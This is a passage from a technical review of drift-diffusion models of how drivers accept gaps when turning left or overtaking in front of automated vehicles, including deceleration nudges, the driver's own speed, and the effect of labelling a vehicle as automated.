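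The two versions make different predictions when the vehicle brakes. In the speed version fitted to the online group, each additional metre per second raises predicted acceptance as much as an extra 0.502 seconds of TTA. With these values, for the faster AV in the left-turn experiment, a second of braking adds 1.1 seconds of TTA but removes 4 m/s, which is equivalent to losing 2.0 seconds. The model therefore predicts that braking will discourage the driver from turning, but in the experiment it encouraged them. Van Waveren avoided this problem by refitting both versions to the left-turn data, after which both reproduced the main patterns. A model can thus have the right structure and describe responses to constant-speed vehicles very well, yet still predict the wrong response to an AV that brakes.

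### Braking as a message

Engineers often treat a vehicle's movement as evidence of what its driver or software intends. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of how automated vehicles share information, uses a slight deceleration as its example of a signal that a vehicle will yield. A deceleration nudge is a counterexample, because the automated vehicle slows down without giving way.

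*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner for an AV approaching a pedestrian. The planner varies the strength of the AV's signal, measured by how much the AV slows the fall in its TTA. The signal is strongest when the time gap is fairly small and the pedestrian could reasonably decide either way, and weaker when the gap is long enough that the pedestrian would probably cross anyway. At some gaps the AV simply drives on.

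The left-turn data support this approach. A deceleration nudge adds 0.50 to the log-odds that the driver turns, which raises a 50% chance of turning to 62% but a 95% chance only to 97%.

A model that accepts any speed profile lets designers estimate the effect of a signal before building it. Zgonnikov and his co-authors simulated deceleration nudges lasting 0.1 to 2.5 seconds at 0.5 to 5 m/s², from an AV that started 90 m away at 15 m/s. Longer and harder nudges made simulated drivers more likely to turn, and generally slower to decide. The strongest nudge slowed the AV to 2.5 m/s, and 98% of simulated drivers turned.

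The researchers expected every driver to turn left in front of a car that had almost stopped, but the model predicted that 2% would stay. They attribute this to the model's inability to reverse a decision to stay. Nobody has tested these predictions on people.

The strongest nudge also shows a danger in modelling drivers who rely on TTA. At its slowest, the AV is 64 m away and travelling at 2.5 m/s, which gives a TTA of almost 26 seconds. But it immediately accelerates again at 5 m/s² and arrives in little more than five seconds, so a driver who relied on the TTA would overestimate the time left. The nudges in the experiment were milder, but TTA still overstated the time left. After 1.25 seconds, the faster AV had a TTA of 4.3 seconds but arrived 3.5 seconds later.

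People can also misread uneven braking. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared ways for an AV to show pedestrians how confident it is. Pedestrians consistently understood explicit messages, but had trouble understanding an AV that expressed low confidence through its motion, probably because it braked irregularly.

Rettenmaier and Bengler tested what happens when an AV starts to give way but then doesn't. At a passage blocked only on the AV's side, the AV began to give way 50 m before the passage, using both the display and the sideways movement. At 30 m it stopped recognising the participant's car and drove on. Every participant reported noticing the failure, but 15 of the 31 crashed. In two earlier experiments where the AV used only one of the two signals, the crash rates were 95% and 97%.

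A deceleration nudge is far milder, since the AV has priority throughout and the driver is waiting at a standstill. Still, Zgonnikov and his co-authors do not recommend it for real AVs yet, because it is ambiguous, drew occasional complaints and would probably be uncomfortable for passengers. In their experiment, passengers would have felt the AV brake at 4 m/s² and then accelerate at the same rate.

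## Adding the driver's own speed: from left turns to overtaking

The left-turn model has no term for the driver's own speed because a driver waiting to turn left is standing still. An overtaking driver is already moving, and in Sevenster and colleagues' experiment, faster drivers accepted more gaps and decided sooner.

The driver's own speed affects the left-turn model indirectly, through the TTA, but in the wrong direction. If the oncoming car is standing still 220 m away, as it was at the start of half of Sevenster's trials, the TTA is 27.5 seconds for a driver at 8 m/s and 18.3 seconds for one at 12 m/s. A shorter TTA means weaker evidence for going, so the model predicts that the faster driver will overtake less often, but Sevenster's participants overtook more often when they were driving faster.

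In *Modeling Gap Acceptance in Overtaking*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023) scored five classes of model, chose the drift-diffusion model, and then looked for a way to add the driver's own speed to it. They used Sevenster's data on 2,097 decisions and removed 339 (16%) because the response time was missing or unrealistic, which left 1,758.

### Three places for the speed

They put the ego vehicle's initial speed, v₀, into three parts of the model. In the drift rate, it becomes one more term alongside TTA and distance:

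s(t) = α × (TTA(t) + β × d(t) + γ × v₀ − θ)

The parameter γ is the number of seconds of TTA that have the same effect as one extra metre per second of the driver's own speed. A faster driver therefore receives stronger evidence for overtaking at every moment of the decision.

In the decision boundary, the same combination of variables replaces the TTA:

b(t) = b₀ ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (TTA(t) + β × d(t) + γ × v₀ − θ)))

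This is an odd way to represent speed, because a positive γ raises the boundary for faster drivers, so they would need more evidence before committing. Sevenster and colleagues had suggested that faster drivers feel more urgency, which would imply a lower boundary. The shorter TTA does lower it, but the speed term counteracts this.

The third place is the starting point. Here a faster driver begins closer to the boundary for overtaking, before seeing the gap at all.

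Mohammad and colleagues combined two versions of each part, which gave eight variants. The last column shows how many of six patterns in the data each variant matched.

| Variant | Speed in the drift rate | Boundary depends on | Starting point | Parameters | Patterns matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | TTA | constant | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | no | TTA | depends on speed | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | yes | TTA | constant | 10 | 3 |
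| 4 | yes | TTA | depends on speed | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | no | TTA, distance | constant | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | no | TTA, distance | depends on speed | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | yes | TTA, distance, speed | constant | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | yes | TTA, distance, speed | depends on speed | 10 | 5 |

Every variant that includes speed in the boundary also includes it in the drift rate, so the comparison does not test the effect of including speed only in the boundary.

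### Choices could not separate the candidates

Two of the six patterns concern the choice. Drivers accept more gaps when the distance is longer and when they are driving faster. The other four concern timing. Rejections take longer than acceptances, both take longer at the greater distance, acceptances get quicker as the driver's speed rises, and rejections take the same time at any speed.

All six variants other than 1 and 5, which have no speed term, could reproduce the rise in acceptance with speed. If Mohammad and colleagues had recorded only whether drivers overtook, they would have had no pattern for choosing among those six.

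The response times ruled out three more variants. Variants 3 and 7, which had speed in the drift rate but a constant starting point, got both effects of speed on timing wrong, as well as the effect of distance. Variant 8 failed only on rejection times, which should not have changed with speed. Variants 2, 4 and 6 matched all the effects, and Mohammad and colleagues chose variant 6 because it has the fewest parameters of the three.

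A simplified example shows why timing can distinguish between models that predict the same choices. The boundaries stay at +1.2 and −1.2, and the drift rate is constant. A slow driver starts at zero with a drift rate of −1, so the evidence favours staying. A faster driver is more likely to go because either the drift rate or the starting point is higher. The times below exclude non-decision time.

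| Driver | Drift rate | Starting point | P(go) | Average time to go | Average time to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | −1 | 0 | 8% | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Fast, speed in the drift rate | −0.5 | 0 | 23% | 1.29 s | 1.29 s |
| Fast, speed in the starting point | −1 | 0.48 | 23% | 0.64 s | 1.27 s |

The two fast drivers overtake equally often. In the first, the weaker drift slows both acceptances and rejections, because the evidence takes longer to reach either boundary. In the second, the evidence starts closer to the boundary for going, so acceptances become quicker, as they did in the data. The shifted starting point also slows rejections, which the data did not show. In the full model, the faster driver's shorter TTA counteracts this slowing, because stronger evidence for staying speeds up rejections.

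### How large the head start is

In variant 6, the starting point is

Z = 2b ÷ (1 + exp(−0.14 × (v₀ − 5.8))) − b

where b is the height of the boundary at the start of the decision and v₀ is in metres per second. The two numbers are fitted values. The slope, 0.14, sets how strongly speed shifts the starting point, and 5.8 m/s is the reference speed at which the driver has no bias. The formula keeps Z between −b and b, so speed alone can never decide the matter.

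For a driver at 8 m/s, the exponential is exp(−0.308) = 0.735 and Z = 2b ÷ 1.735 − b = 0.15b, so the evidence starts 15% of the way from neutral to the boundary for overtaking. At 12 m/s, the exponential is 0.420 and Z = 0.41b, so the evidence starts 41% of the way to that boundary.

The reference speed is 21 km/h, and the lead vehicle in the experiment drove at 30 km/h. A driver following at the lead vehicle's speed starts about 18% of the way towards overtaking. Only a driver who had slowed well below that speed would start out favouring "stay". So nearly every driver in the data started with some bias towards overtaking, which fits Sevenster's idea that overtaking had become the default by the time the last car of the platoon had passed.

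The head start is only part of the effect of speed, because speed also enters through the TTA. Mohammad and colleagues do not write out their formula for TTA, but variants 1 and 5 failed to keep rejection times constant across speeds, which could not have happened if speed had entered those variants nowhere. The fitted drift rate is

s(t) = 0.07 × (TTA(t) + 0.11 × d(t) − 47)

With the oncoming car standing 220 m away, raising the driver's speed from 8 to 12 m/s cuts the TTA by 9.2 seconds and lowers the drift rate by 0.64. The boundary in this model is at about 1.3, so the same increase in speed raises the starting point by about 0.33. After the driver has gathered evidence for half a second, the lower drift rate has cancelled the higher starting point. In the researchers' simulations, acceptance still rises with speed, but the opposing effect is clearly not small. Anyone reusing these values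 should check how the published code calculates the TTA.

The model is also easier to interpret if speed affects the starting point rather than the drift rate. Some participants may have been driving faster because they already meant to overtake, and a starting-point bias can represent that intention without implying that speed makes a gap look better. An AV could use the driver's speed to predict an overtake in either case.

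The two explanations differ in what an AV could achieve by braking. A driver at 12 m/s needs about 0.8 more units of evidence to commit to overtaking, while a driver at 8 m/s needs 1.1 more. If the model is right, faster drivers who overtake will tend to commit earlier, so they will see less of any change in the AV's speed before they commit.

### How much the tick-list can bear

The six patterns describe the direction of an effect, such as "acceptance increases with distance", so a variant gets a tick if its predictions move the right way, even if they move half or twice as far as the data. There is also no stated limit on how much a rejection time can change and still count as constant, and variant 8 was excluded for failing that pattern alone.

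Mohammad and colleagues used the BIC to fit each variant, but they did not report the values or use them to rank the variants. With 1,758 decisions, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 7.5 points to the BIC. Variant 4 has two more parameters than variant 6, so the BIC would favour it only if its better fit outweighed a penalty of about 15 points. The tick-list does not show whether it does. Mohammad and colleagues also judged every variant on the data they had fitted it to, without the cross-validation that Zgonnikov and colleagues had used for left turns.

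The two patterns that most influenced the model comparison, faster acceptances and unchanged rejection times at higher speed, are also the least certain. This is because Sevenster and colleagues estimated a single effect of speed on response time for acceptances and rejections together.

The way responses were timed could produce the same split by itself. An acceptance ends when the car reaches the lane divider, which happens sooner at higher speed, whereas a rejection ends at the peak of the swerve, which has no fixed position. A model could represent this with a non-decision time that depends on speed and on the choice. All eight variants instead use one average non-decision time for everybody, estimated at 1.0 second in variant 6. By Sevenster's regression, a typical acceptance at 160 m and 10 m/s took 1.55 seconds, so about two-thirds of that was non-decision time.

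The speed-dependent starting point may not be an artefact. Bontje and colleagues report that it also improved the fit to a later set of overtaking decisions, for which Mohammad and colleagues timed acceptances differently. But the 2023 data don't settle whether it is one.

### Three speeds and one driver

The fitting software could not easily handle a speed that differed in every trial, so Mohammad and colleagues sorted the initial speeds into three classes, which gave six situations with the two distances. The starting-point formula has two parameters and describes an S-shaped curve, but three classes are hardly enough to test that shape. Between 8 and 12 m/s the curve is almost a straight line, with the starting point 15% of the way at 8 m/s, 29% at 10 m/s and 41% at 12 m/s.

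Outside that range, the formula gives strange results. It predicts that a driver following a truck at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) would start 82% of the way to deciding to overtake before looking at the opposite lane. The lead vehicle always drove at 30 km/h, so the experiment cannot show whether the driver's speed matters in itself or only relative to the lead vehicle's. A formula using the difference between the two speeds would fit these data equally well, and it would give the driver behind the truck a much smaller bias.

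The model does not include the lead vehicle, although Farah and Toledo had found that its speed affects the critical gap. The researchers also left out the distance between the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle, because sorting it into classes would have left too few decisions in each. Three classes of following distance would have cut the average from 293 decisions per situation to 98. A driver who is faster than the lead vehicle is also closing in on it, so some of the apparent effect of the driver's speed could come from following closely.

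Mohammad and colleagues fitted all variants to the pooled decisions of all participants, treating them as one average driver. If bolder participants tended to follow at a higher speed and accept most gaps, while cautious ones followed more slowly and accepted few, the pooled data would show acceptance rising with speed even if no participant took their own speed into account. Sevenster's regression guards against this by giving each driver a separate constant. The drift-diffusion model does not, so its slope of 0.14 may mix differences between drivers with the effect of speed on each driver.

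Pooling can also make drivers look less responsive to the gap than they are. If one driver always goes at 220 m and another never does, the pooled data make it look as if drivers choose at random at that distance. That may be one reason why α is only 0.07, compared with 0.55 in the left-turn model with the AV. Another is that TTAs with a stationary oncoming car are long and vary by many seconds, so each second affects the decision less. Whatever the cause, the two values are not interchangeable.

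### Nobody met an automated vehicle

As far as the participants knew, none of the oncoming cars in the data was an AV. The oncoming car also moved the same way in every trial, starting from a standstill.

The oncoming car's start is a bigger change of motion than any deceleration nudge in the left-turn experiment. For a driver at 10 m/s and a car 160 m away, the TTA falls from 14.8 to 9.7 seconds in the first second after the car sets off. But the car set off in every trial, so the data do not allow a comparison between drivers who met this change and drivers who did not. Mohammad and colleagues also did not include a model variant whose drift rate stayed constant during the decision. The model can therefore represent a driver who notices the oncoming car's change of speed, but these data do not show that the drivers noticed it.

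The shrinking boundary has equally little support. With k at 0.02, the boundary for a driver at 10 m/s and 220 m falls only from 1.39 to 1.24 in the first 2.2 seconds, and a later version with constant boundaries fit the same decisions just as well.

The 2023 model establishes that the structure built for a driver at a stop line can also describe a driver who is already moving, provided that the driver's speed is included separately. The term "high speed" needs some qualification, because the average participant was driving at about 36 km/h when the decision began, on a road with a limit of 80 km/h, and the oncoming car started from a standstill.

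## Overtaking in front of an automated vehicle that changes speed

Mohammad and colleagues (2024) ran an overtaking experiment in which the oncoming vehicle often braked while the driver was deciding. Participants believed that the vehicle was automated in one session and driven by a person in the other. The researchers expected the braking to make drivers more willing to overtake and the belief to make no difference. They detected no effect of either.

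### Four gaps and three speed profiles

The participants, 15 men and 15 women aged 18 to 35, drove on a straight rural road with a speed limit of 80 km/h. In each trial, cruise control held the participant's vehicle behind a truck while three cars passed in the opposite lane. After a beep the participant took over, and the truck slowed from 60 to 45 km/h over four seconds to give them a reason to overtake. The truck hid the opposite lane. When the participant steered out to look, the oncoming vehicle appeared 240 or 280 m away, with a TTA of 6 or 10 seconds.

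The simulator produced the right TTA by adjusting the oncoming vehicle's speed:

oncoming speed = distance ÷ TTA − ego speed

In a third of the trials, the oncoming vehicle kept this speed. In the rest, it braked soon after coming into view, at 2.5 m/s² (a weak nudge) or 5 m/s² (a strong nudge). The braking lasted two seconds, and the vehicle took another two to regain its speed. A strong nudge briefly slows the vehicle by 10 m/s and leaves it 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been. Both figures are half as large for a weak nudge.

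The table shows the four gaps for a participant travelling at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h), the median speed. The delay is how much later the two vehicles would meet if the participant held that speed. The probabilities come from the researchers' logistic regression for a typical participant facing an AV at constant speed.

| Distance | TTA | Oncoming speed | Lowest speed in a strong nudge | Delay from a strong nudge | P(overtake) |
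|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 m | 6 s | 94 km/h | 58 km/h | 0.5 s | 16% |
| 240 m | 10 s | 37 km/h | 1 km/h | 0.8 s | 38% |
| 280 m | 6 s | 118 km/h | 82 km/h | 0.4 s | 57% |
| 280 m | 10 s | 51 km/h | 15 km/h | 0.7 s | 81% |

Participants experienced every combination of gap, speed profile and label five times. Ten more trials had a TTA of only 2 seconds, to discourage participants from overtaking without looking. Participants wore noise-cancelling headphones so that they could not hear the experimenter pretending to drive.

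### Distance counted for more than time

The regression covers 3,438 decisions. Mohammad and colleagues rescaled distance, TTA and ego speed so that each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change (20 m for distance, 2 seconds for TTA). The intervals below are the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
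| Distance | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.88 to 1.04 |
| TTA | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| Ego speed | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Weak nudge | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.26 |
| Strong nudge | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.27 |
| HDV label | 0.009 | 0.16 | −0.30 to 0.32 |

Each extra metre of distance adds 0.048 to the log-odds of overtaking, nearly the same as the 0.0475 that Sevenster and colleagues found with shorter distances and a different lead vehicle. An extra second of TTA adds only 0.29, about as much as 6 m of distance.

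As a result, drivers accepted some dangerous gaps more often than safer ones. A typical participant overtook 57% of the time when the oncoming vehicle was 280 m and 6 seconds away, but only 38% of the time when it was 240 m and 10 seconds away. The average overtake in Hegeman's Dutch recordings took 7.8 seconds, so a driver with 6 seconds has to accelerate hard.

Ego speed mattered although it varied little. According to the master's thesis in which Mohammad and colleagues first described the experiment, the slower half of the starting speeds averaged 13.1 m/s and the faster half 14.4 m/s. If the speeds were normally distributed, an extra metre per second had about the same effect as an extra 13 m of distance, compared with 17.6 m in Sevenster's experiment.

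The new estimate separates the driver's speed from TTA, because a faster driver no longer has a shorter TTA. But the simulator kept TTA fixed by slowing the oncoming vehicle, so a participant who drove 1 m/s faster also met a vehicle that was 1 m/s slower. Few people could see such a small difference at 240 m, so the driver's own speed is the more likely cause. Intention may also have contributed. Participants who swung out early were probably driving faster, because the truck was still slowing during the first four seconds, and they may have been more eager to overtake.

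Participants accepted fewer gaps as each session went on, whereas in Farah and Toledo's experiment the desire to overtake had risen slightly with time.

Drivers accepted gaps 1.15 seconds sooner than they rejected them. An extra 10 m of distance added about 0.065 seconds to the time they took to reject a gap, but had no clear effect on the time they took to accept one. In the thesis, Mohammad and colleagues also tried replacing the acceleration threshold they used to time acceptances with the moment the car crossed the lane divider or the moment it had fully entered the opposite lane. Both alternatives changed the result for the effect of distance on acceptance times, but not the findings about nudges and labels.

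### What the nudges did not do

The p-values for the weak and strong nudges were 0.56 and 0.51. Average response times differed by less than 0.05 seconds between the three speed profiles. For a driver with a 50% chance of overtaking, the interval for the strong nudge is consistent with a true probability of 47% to 57%.

This rules out an effect as large as the one in left turns, where a deceleration nudge raised the log-odds of accepting the gap by 0.50. But an effect that large was unlikely from the start, because a strong nudge delayed the meeting by an average of 0.6 seconds over the four gaps. If drivers had noticed the whole delay and treated it like any other 0.6 seconds of TTA, their log-odds of accepting would have risen by only 0.18 (0.6 × 0.29). With a standard error of 0.10, an experiment of this size would fail to detect an effect of 0.18 more than half the time.

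In left turns, one second of TTA had an effect of 1.82, six times as large as in overtaking. A delay of the same length therefore influences an overtaking driver much less, even one who sees it perfectly. The experiment does show that drivers did not treat the braking as a sign that the vehicle was giving way, since that should have had a much larger effect.

The regression also estimates a single effect for each nudge across all four gaps. In the slowest case, a strong nudge brought the vehicle almost to a standstill, while in the fastest it was still travelling at 82 km/h. An effect that existed only for slow vehicles could therefore go undetected.

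### What the label did not do

The coefficient for the HDV label is 0.009 (p = 0.96), but this does not establish that the label makes no difference, because the standard error is large (0.16). The 95% interval for the odds ratio, the odds of overtaking in front of an HDV divided by the odds in front of an AV, runs from 0.74 to 1.38. If a typical participant overtakes 48% of the time in front of an AV, the true figure for an HDV could be anywhere from 40% to 56%.

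This result is fairly tight in terms of distance, since a change of 0.31 in the log-odds is equivalent to 6.5 m, or 2.5% of the average distance in the experiment. It is looser in terms of time, since the same change is equivalent to about 1.1 seconds of TTA. The difference between 40% and 56% would still matter to someone simulating traffic to predict the number of overtakes.

The 0.009 also applies only to participants who met the AVs first. For those who met the HDVs first, the regression adds 0.22 (standard error 0.23), which gives 0.23. The difference may arise because people were more cautious in their second session, which would lower the estimate for the group that met the HDVs second and raise it for the group that met them first. Averaging the two groups cancels this order effect and gives about 0.12, with a standard error that is also roughly 0.12. This is still compatible with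 no effect, and the estimate is slightly in the direction of more overtaking in front of human drivers, so it gives no evidence that people took greater risks with AVs.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Mohammad and colleagues found substantial differences between individuals. A few participants overtook more often in front of HDVs, and a few others did so more often in front of AVs.

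It is unclear how strongly participants believed the label. They rated both sessions as equally safe (3.9 out of 5). When asked whether the AV and the HDV behaved differently, they gave an average rating of 3.1 out of 5 (SD 1.3). The researchers call this moderate certainty, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants seem to have been divided over whether the vehicles differed, although the two behaved identically. The paper does not report whether participants believed that the experimenter was driving.

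The researchers also announced the vehicle's label, AV or HDV, at the start of each session, so participants knew it before the vehicle appeared. On a real road, a driver would have to recognise an AV by a roof sensor or an empty seat from more than 200 m away, which is hardly possible. Mohammad and colleagues suggest mixing AVs and HDVs within a session, but note that participants might then be unable to tell them apart.

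They conclude that future models of overtaking do not necessarily need a term for vehicle type. That is a sensible default for overtaking at these distances, but experiments on the label in other manoeuvres have given conflicting results, which the next section covers.

### An eight-parameter model

Having found no effect of the label, the researchers left it out and fitted drift-diffusion models to the 3,109 decisions with usable response times, treating all participants as one average driver. The drift rate depends on TTA and distance, as in the earlier overtaking model:

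s(t) = 0.05 × (TTA(t) + 0.52 × d(t) − 148)

The boundaries are constant, at +1.4 for overtaking and −1.4 for staying. The starting point depends on the driver's initial speed v₀ in m/s:

Z = 2.8 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.11 × (v₀ − 8.48))) − 1.4

The remaining two of the eight parameters are the average non-decision time, 0.53 seconds, and its variation, 0.10 seconds.

Each metre counts as much as 0.52 seconds of TTA, almost five times as much as in the model fitted to Sevenster's data. The evidence changes direction at 265 m if the TTA is 10 seconds, and at 273 m if it is 6 seconds. The modelled decision therefore depends almost entirely on distance, and TTA matters mostly because a faster vehicle closes the distance sooner.

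Mohammad and colleagues compared this model with a seven-parameter version whose starting point was the same at every speed. They checked both against ten patterns in the data, and the seven-parameter version missed only one, the rise in acceptance with ego speed. It had little chance of matching that pattern, because the experiment held the TTA fixed and this version had no other way to take the driver's speed into account. The comparison shows that the model needs to include speed, but not that speed should affect the starting point, since the researchers did not try a version with speed in the drift rate.

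The response times better support a starting point that depends on speed. If a faster driver starts closer to the boundary for overtaking, acceptances should come sooner and rejections later. In Sevenster's experiment, rejection times did not change with speed, possibly because a faster driver also had a shorter TTA. In the new experiment, where TTA did not depend on speed, faster drivers accepted gaps slightly sooner and rejected them slightly later. Both effects are small (0.02 and 0.04 seconds per standard deviation of speed) but in the predicted direction.

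The size of the model's speed effect on choices is less convincing. At 13.1 m/s the evidence starts 25% of the way to the boundary for overtaking, and at 14.4 m/s it starts 31% of the way. By a rough calculation with a constant drift rate, this raises the probability of overtaking by about 4 percentage points, whereas the regression implies a difference closer to 15 or 20 points. The regression compares each participant's faster and slower trials, while the model was fitted to pooled decisions, in which the effect may be weaker. Still, checking only whether acceptance rises with speed would miss a discrepancy of this size.

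Both versions also had the same drift rate, which changes with the AV's speed from moment to moment. Since the nudges had no detectable effect, a model that ignored the braking might have matched the same ten patterns. The experiment shows that a model with a changing drift rate is compatible with drivers who do not respond to nudges, but not that drivers keep track of the vehicle's speed.

### How far boundaries need to shrink

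Models of gap acceptance have used shrinking boundaries since 2022, when Zgonnikov and colleagues needed them to explain why drivers took slightly longer to accept a left-turn gap with a longer TTA. Bontje and Zgonnikov adopted this assumption for left turns, as did Mohammad and colleagues in their 2023 overtaking model, but neither group tested constant boundaries.

When researchers tested shrinking boundaries on vehicles that changed speed, constant boundaries were sufficient. In the left-turn experiment with nudges, Zgonnikov and colleagues found that shrinking boundaries did not improve the fit. In the new overtaking experiment, Mohammad and colleagues found that the shrinking versions either reduced to the constant one or fitted worse. They also fitted the eight-parameter model to the decisions from Sevenster's experiment, where the oncoming car accelerated from a standstill, and it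 described them about as well as the nine-parameter 2023 model. They estimated all eight values again, so this was a refit rather than a prediction.

In a preprint of the 2024 paper, Mohammad and colleagues reported that two versions of the model with shrinking boundaries matched only four and seven of the ten patterns, while the same two versions with constant boundaries matched nine and ten. This comparison cannot be fair. A shrinking boundary becomes constant when k, the steepness of its fall, is zero, so a model with a shrinking boundary can always fit at least as well as one with a constant boundary, apart from the penalty for its extra parameter. The low scores must therefore come from the fitting software, which Mohammad and colleagues mention in the thesis did not find the best solution for the shrinking version. The evidence shows that shrinking boundaries are unnecessary for these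 data, but not that they are wrong.

Response times increased with TTA in this experiment too, the pattern that shrinking boundaries were meant to explain. Constant boundaries are still enough for overtaking, probably because the evidence in the fitted model soon favours staying in all four situations. After one second at constant speed, the drift rate is between −0.40 and −1.95. A longer TTA brings it closer to zero, so the evidence takes longer to reach either boundary, and both acceptances and rejections slow down. In the 2022 left turns, some gaps were good enough for the evidence to favour going, so with constant boundaries a longer TTA would have made acceptances faster.

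Shrinking boundaries may therefore still be useful where drivers have a clearly adequate gap but take longer when they have more time. Bontje and colleagues cite one such case outside driving, a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which shrinking boundaries better fitted the behaviour of pedestrians who had a narrowing window to cross. They also describe two models of emergency braking and steering that include shrinking boundaries, but the fitted boundaries hardly move.

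The way the models were fitted could also affect whether shrinking or constant boundaries are favoured. The 2022 left-turn study and Ma's study fitted each participant separately and favoured shrinking boundaries, while the two experiments with nudging vehicles pooled all participants and favoured constant ones. Pooling mixes hasty and hesitant people, which could hide a small effect of urgency. However, a constant boundary is the better choice for predicting how an average driver overtakes in front of an AV, because it predicts this equally well with one fewer parameter.

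### A nudge in the fitted model

The fitted values show how little a strong nudge changes the evidence. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is 280 m away with a TTA of 10 seconds, so the two vehicles are closing at 28 m/s. The drift rate starts at

0.05 × (10 + 0.52 × 280 − 148) = 0.38

After one second, the vehicle is 252 m away if it has kept its speed. If it has been braking at 5 m/s², it is 254.5 m away and the closing speed has fallen to 23 m/s, so the TTA is 11.1 seconds.

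constant speed: 0.05 × (9 + 0.52 × 252 − 148) = −0.40

strong nudge: 0.05 × (11.1 + 0.52 × 254.5 − 148) = −0.23

The evidence favours staying in both cases. This calculation assumes that braking starts as soon as the vehicle appears. In the experiment it started soon after, so the real difference was slightly smaller. For the other three gaps, the same second of braking changes the drift rate by 0.10 to 0.19.

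Over that first second, the nudge adds only 0.07 units of evidence, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the left-turn model, where the boundaries are at almost the same height, watching a second of braking added 0.29 units. After two seconds, the nudge has added 0.39 units, but by then many drivers who will overtake have already decided.

The nudge has little effect in this model because the driver's decision depends mostly on distance. Braking changes a vehicle's speed at once but its position only gradually, so a driver who mainly watches distance notices almost no change at first.

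### Why drivers did not respond

Mohammad and colleagues were surprised by the result and offer several explanations, one of which is that people may be unable to see such changes of speed at 240 to 280 m. The geometry supports this. If a 1.8 m wide vehicle starts 280 m away and closes at 28 m/s, its image reaches the growth rate that Farah gives as the minimum for judging time to collision only when it is about 130 m away, more than five seconds after it appears. The nudge ends after four seconds. Braking also makes the image grow more slowly, so the driver would have to notice a drop in a growth rate that is still too low to see. Brake lights help a driver who is following another car, but those on an oncoming vehicle face away from the driver.

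Poor perception of speed can explain why drivers responded to the starting TTA but not to the nudges. To respond to the TTA, they must have picked up something about the vehicle's speed, but they could have done this by watching its position. From 280 m, a vehicle with a TTA of 6 seconds comes 47 m closer in the first second, and one with a TTA of 10 seconds comes 28 m closer. This 19 m difference is much easier to notice than the 2.5 m that a strong nudge makes in the same time.

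The second explanation, which Mohammad and colleagues suspect, is that their simulator's 65-inch screen was too coarse to show small changes. If the screen was 1,920 pixels wide and showed a 90-degree view, a 1.8 m wide vehicle 280 m away would be about six pixels wide, and one second of strong braking would change its width by less than a tenth of a pixel. A driver on a real road might not do much better at first, because the same change is about a quarter of a minute of arc and normal eyesight resolves about one minute. After two seconds the difference grows to just over a minute of arc, so a real driver might start to see what the screen could not show. The simulator therefore probably didn't create the problem, though it may have made it worse.

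Drivers may also have decided too early for the braking to matter. In the thesis, Mohammad and colleagues discarded some response times as too short, but could not tell whether the equipment had caused them or people had decided before they had properly looked. Zgonnikov and colleagues also saw signs that drivers turning left often committed early to waiting, even on fairly weak evidence.

Early commitment explains the acceptances better than the rejections. Drivers who stayed in their lane took over a second longer to respond, so many of them should have seen most of the braking, but their choices and response times hardly differed between profiles. However, the measured times run to the peak of the swerve, which comes after the decision, so these drivers saw less of the braking than the times suggest. Both explanations are probably partly true. Comparing the nudge's effect on slow and fast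 deciders would help to weigh them, and others can do this with the published data.

In the thesis, Mohammad and colleagues also identified participants who braked at first, as if to reject the gap, and then overtook. If a nudge works by getting such drivers to overtake, the model cannot represent that effect, because its decision process ends at the first boundary it reaches and the researchers fitted the model only to final decisions. Mohammad and colleagues say that researchers have not yet studied what makes overtaking drivers reverse a rejection.

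Age is the weakest explanation. The researchers note that young people who have played video games may take more risks in a simulator and pay less attention to what the oncoming vehicle does. But the participants in the left-turn experiment were 22 to 28 years old and drove in a similar simulator with a smaller screen, and they did respond to nudges. The distance changed most between the two experiments, from 80 m to at least 240 m.

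Participants may also have learned to ignore the braking. Two-thirds of the vehicles in the main trials braked, and all of these sped up again two seconds later. Anyone who saw the braking would have found after a few trials that it never meant the vehicle was yielding.

An AV would probably influence an overtaking driver more by slowing down before the driver looks than by slowing down afterwards. At 280 m, the probability of overtaking rose from 57% to 81% when the oncoming vehicle travelled at 51 km/h instead of 118 km/h, because the vehicle was already slow when it came into view and stayed slow while the driver watched.

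## Whether drivers accept smaller gaps because a vehicle is automated

In Mohammad and colleagues' study, overtaking drivers behaved much the same whether or not they thought the oncoming vehicle was automated. One could reasonably have expected them to take more risks with the AV. Millard-Ball (2018) treated a pedestrian and an AV as players in a game of chicken, where each would like to go first and the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. A pedestrian who knows that the AV always gives way can go first every time. A driver at a junction could reason the same way and pull out into a gap that would be too small in front of a human driver.

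### Smaller gaps in front of AVs

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, tested this idea on 17 people in a simulator. Participants waited at a stop sign to turn into a stream of cars travelling at 50 km/h. Only one gap was wide enough to enter, and a participant who took it would force the next car to brake. That car was automated at half of the junctions and human-driven at the other half. The researchers told participants that the automated cars drove defensively to avoid collisions, but all the cars drove alike. In one of two blocks, participants could earn extra money by finishing within a time limit.

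| Share of gaps accepted | In front of an AV | In front of an HDV |
|---|---|---|
| With a time limit | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| Without a time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |

Under the time limit, the odds of accepting the gap were 3.6 times as high in front of an AV. The overtaking data are compatible with an odds ratio of at most about 1.35 in that direction, so the effect of the AV label cannot be the same size everywhere.

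Trende and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002 for the block with the time limit. But their test treats the 168 decisions as independent, when 17 people made about ten each, so the result is less certain than it looks. Without a time limit, the difference went the other way, at 23 out of 85 gaps against 29 out of 85, and could easily be chance.

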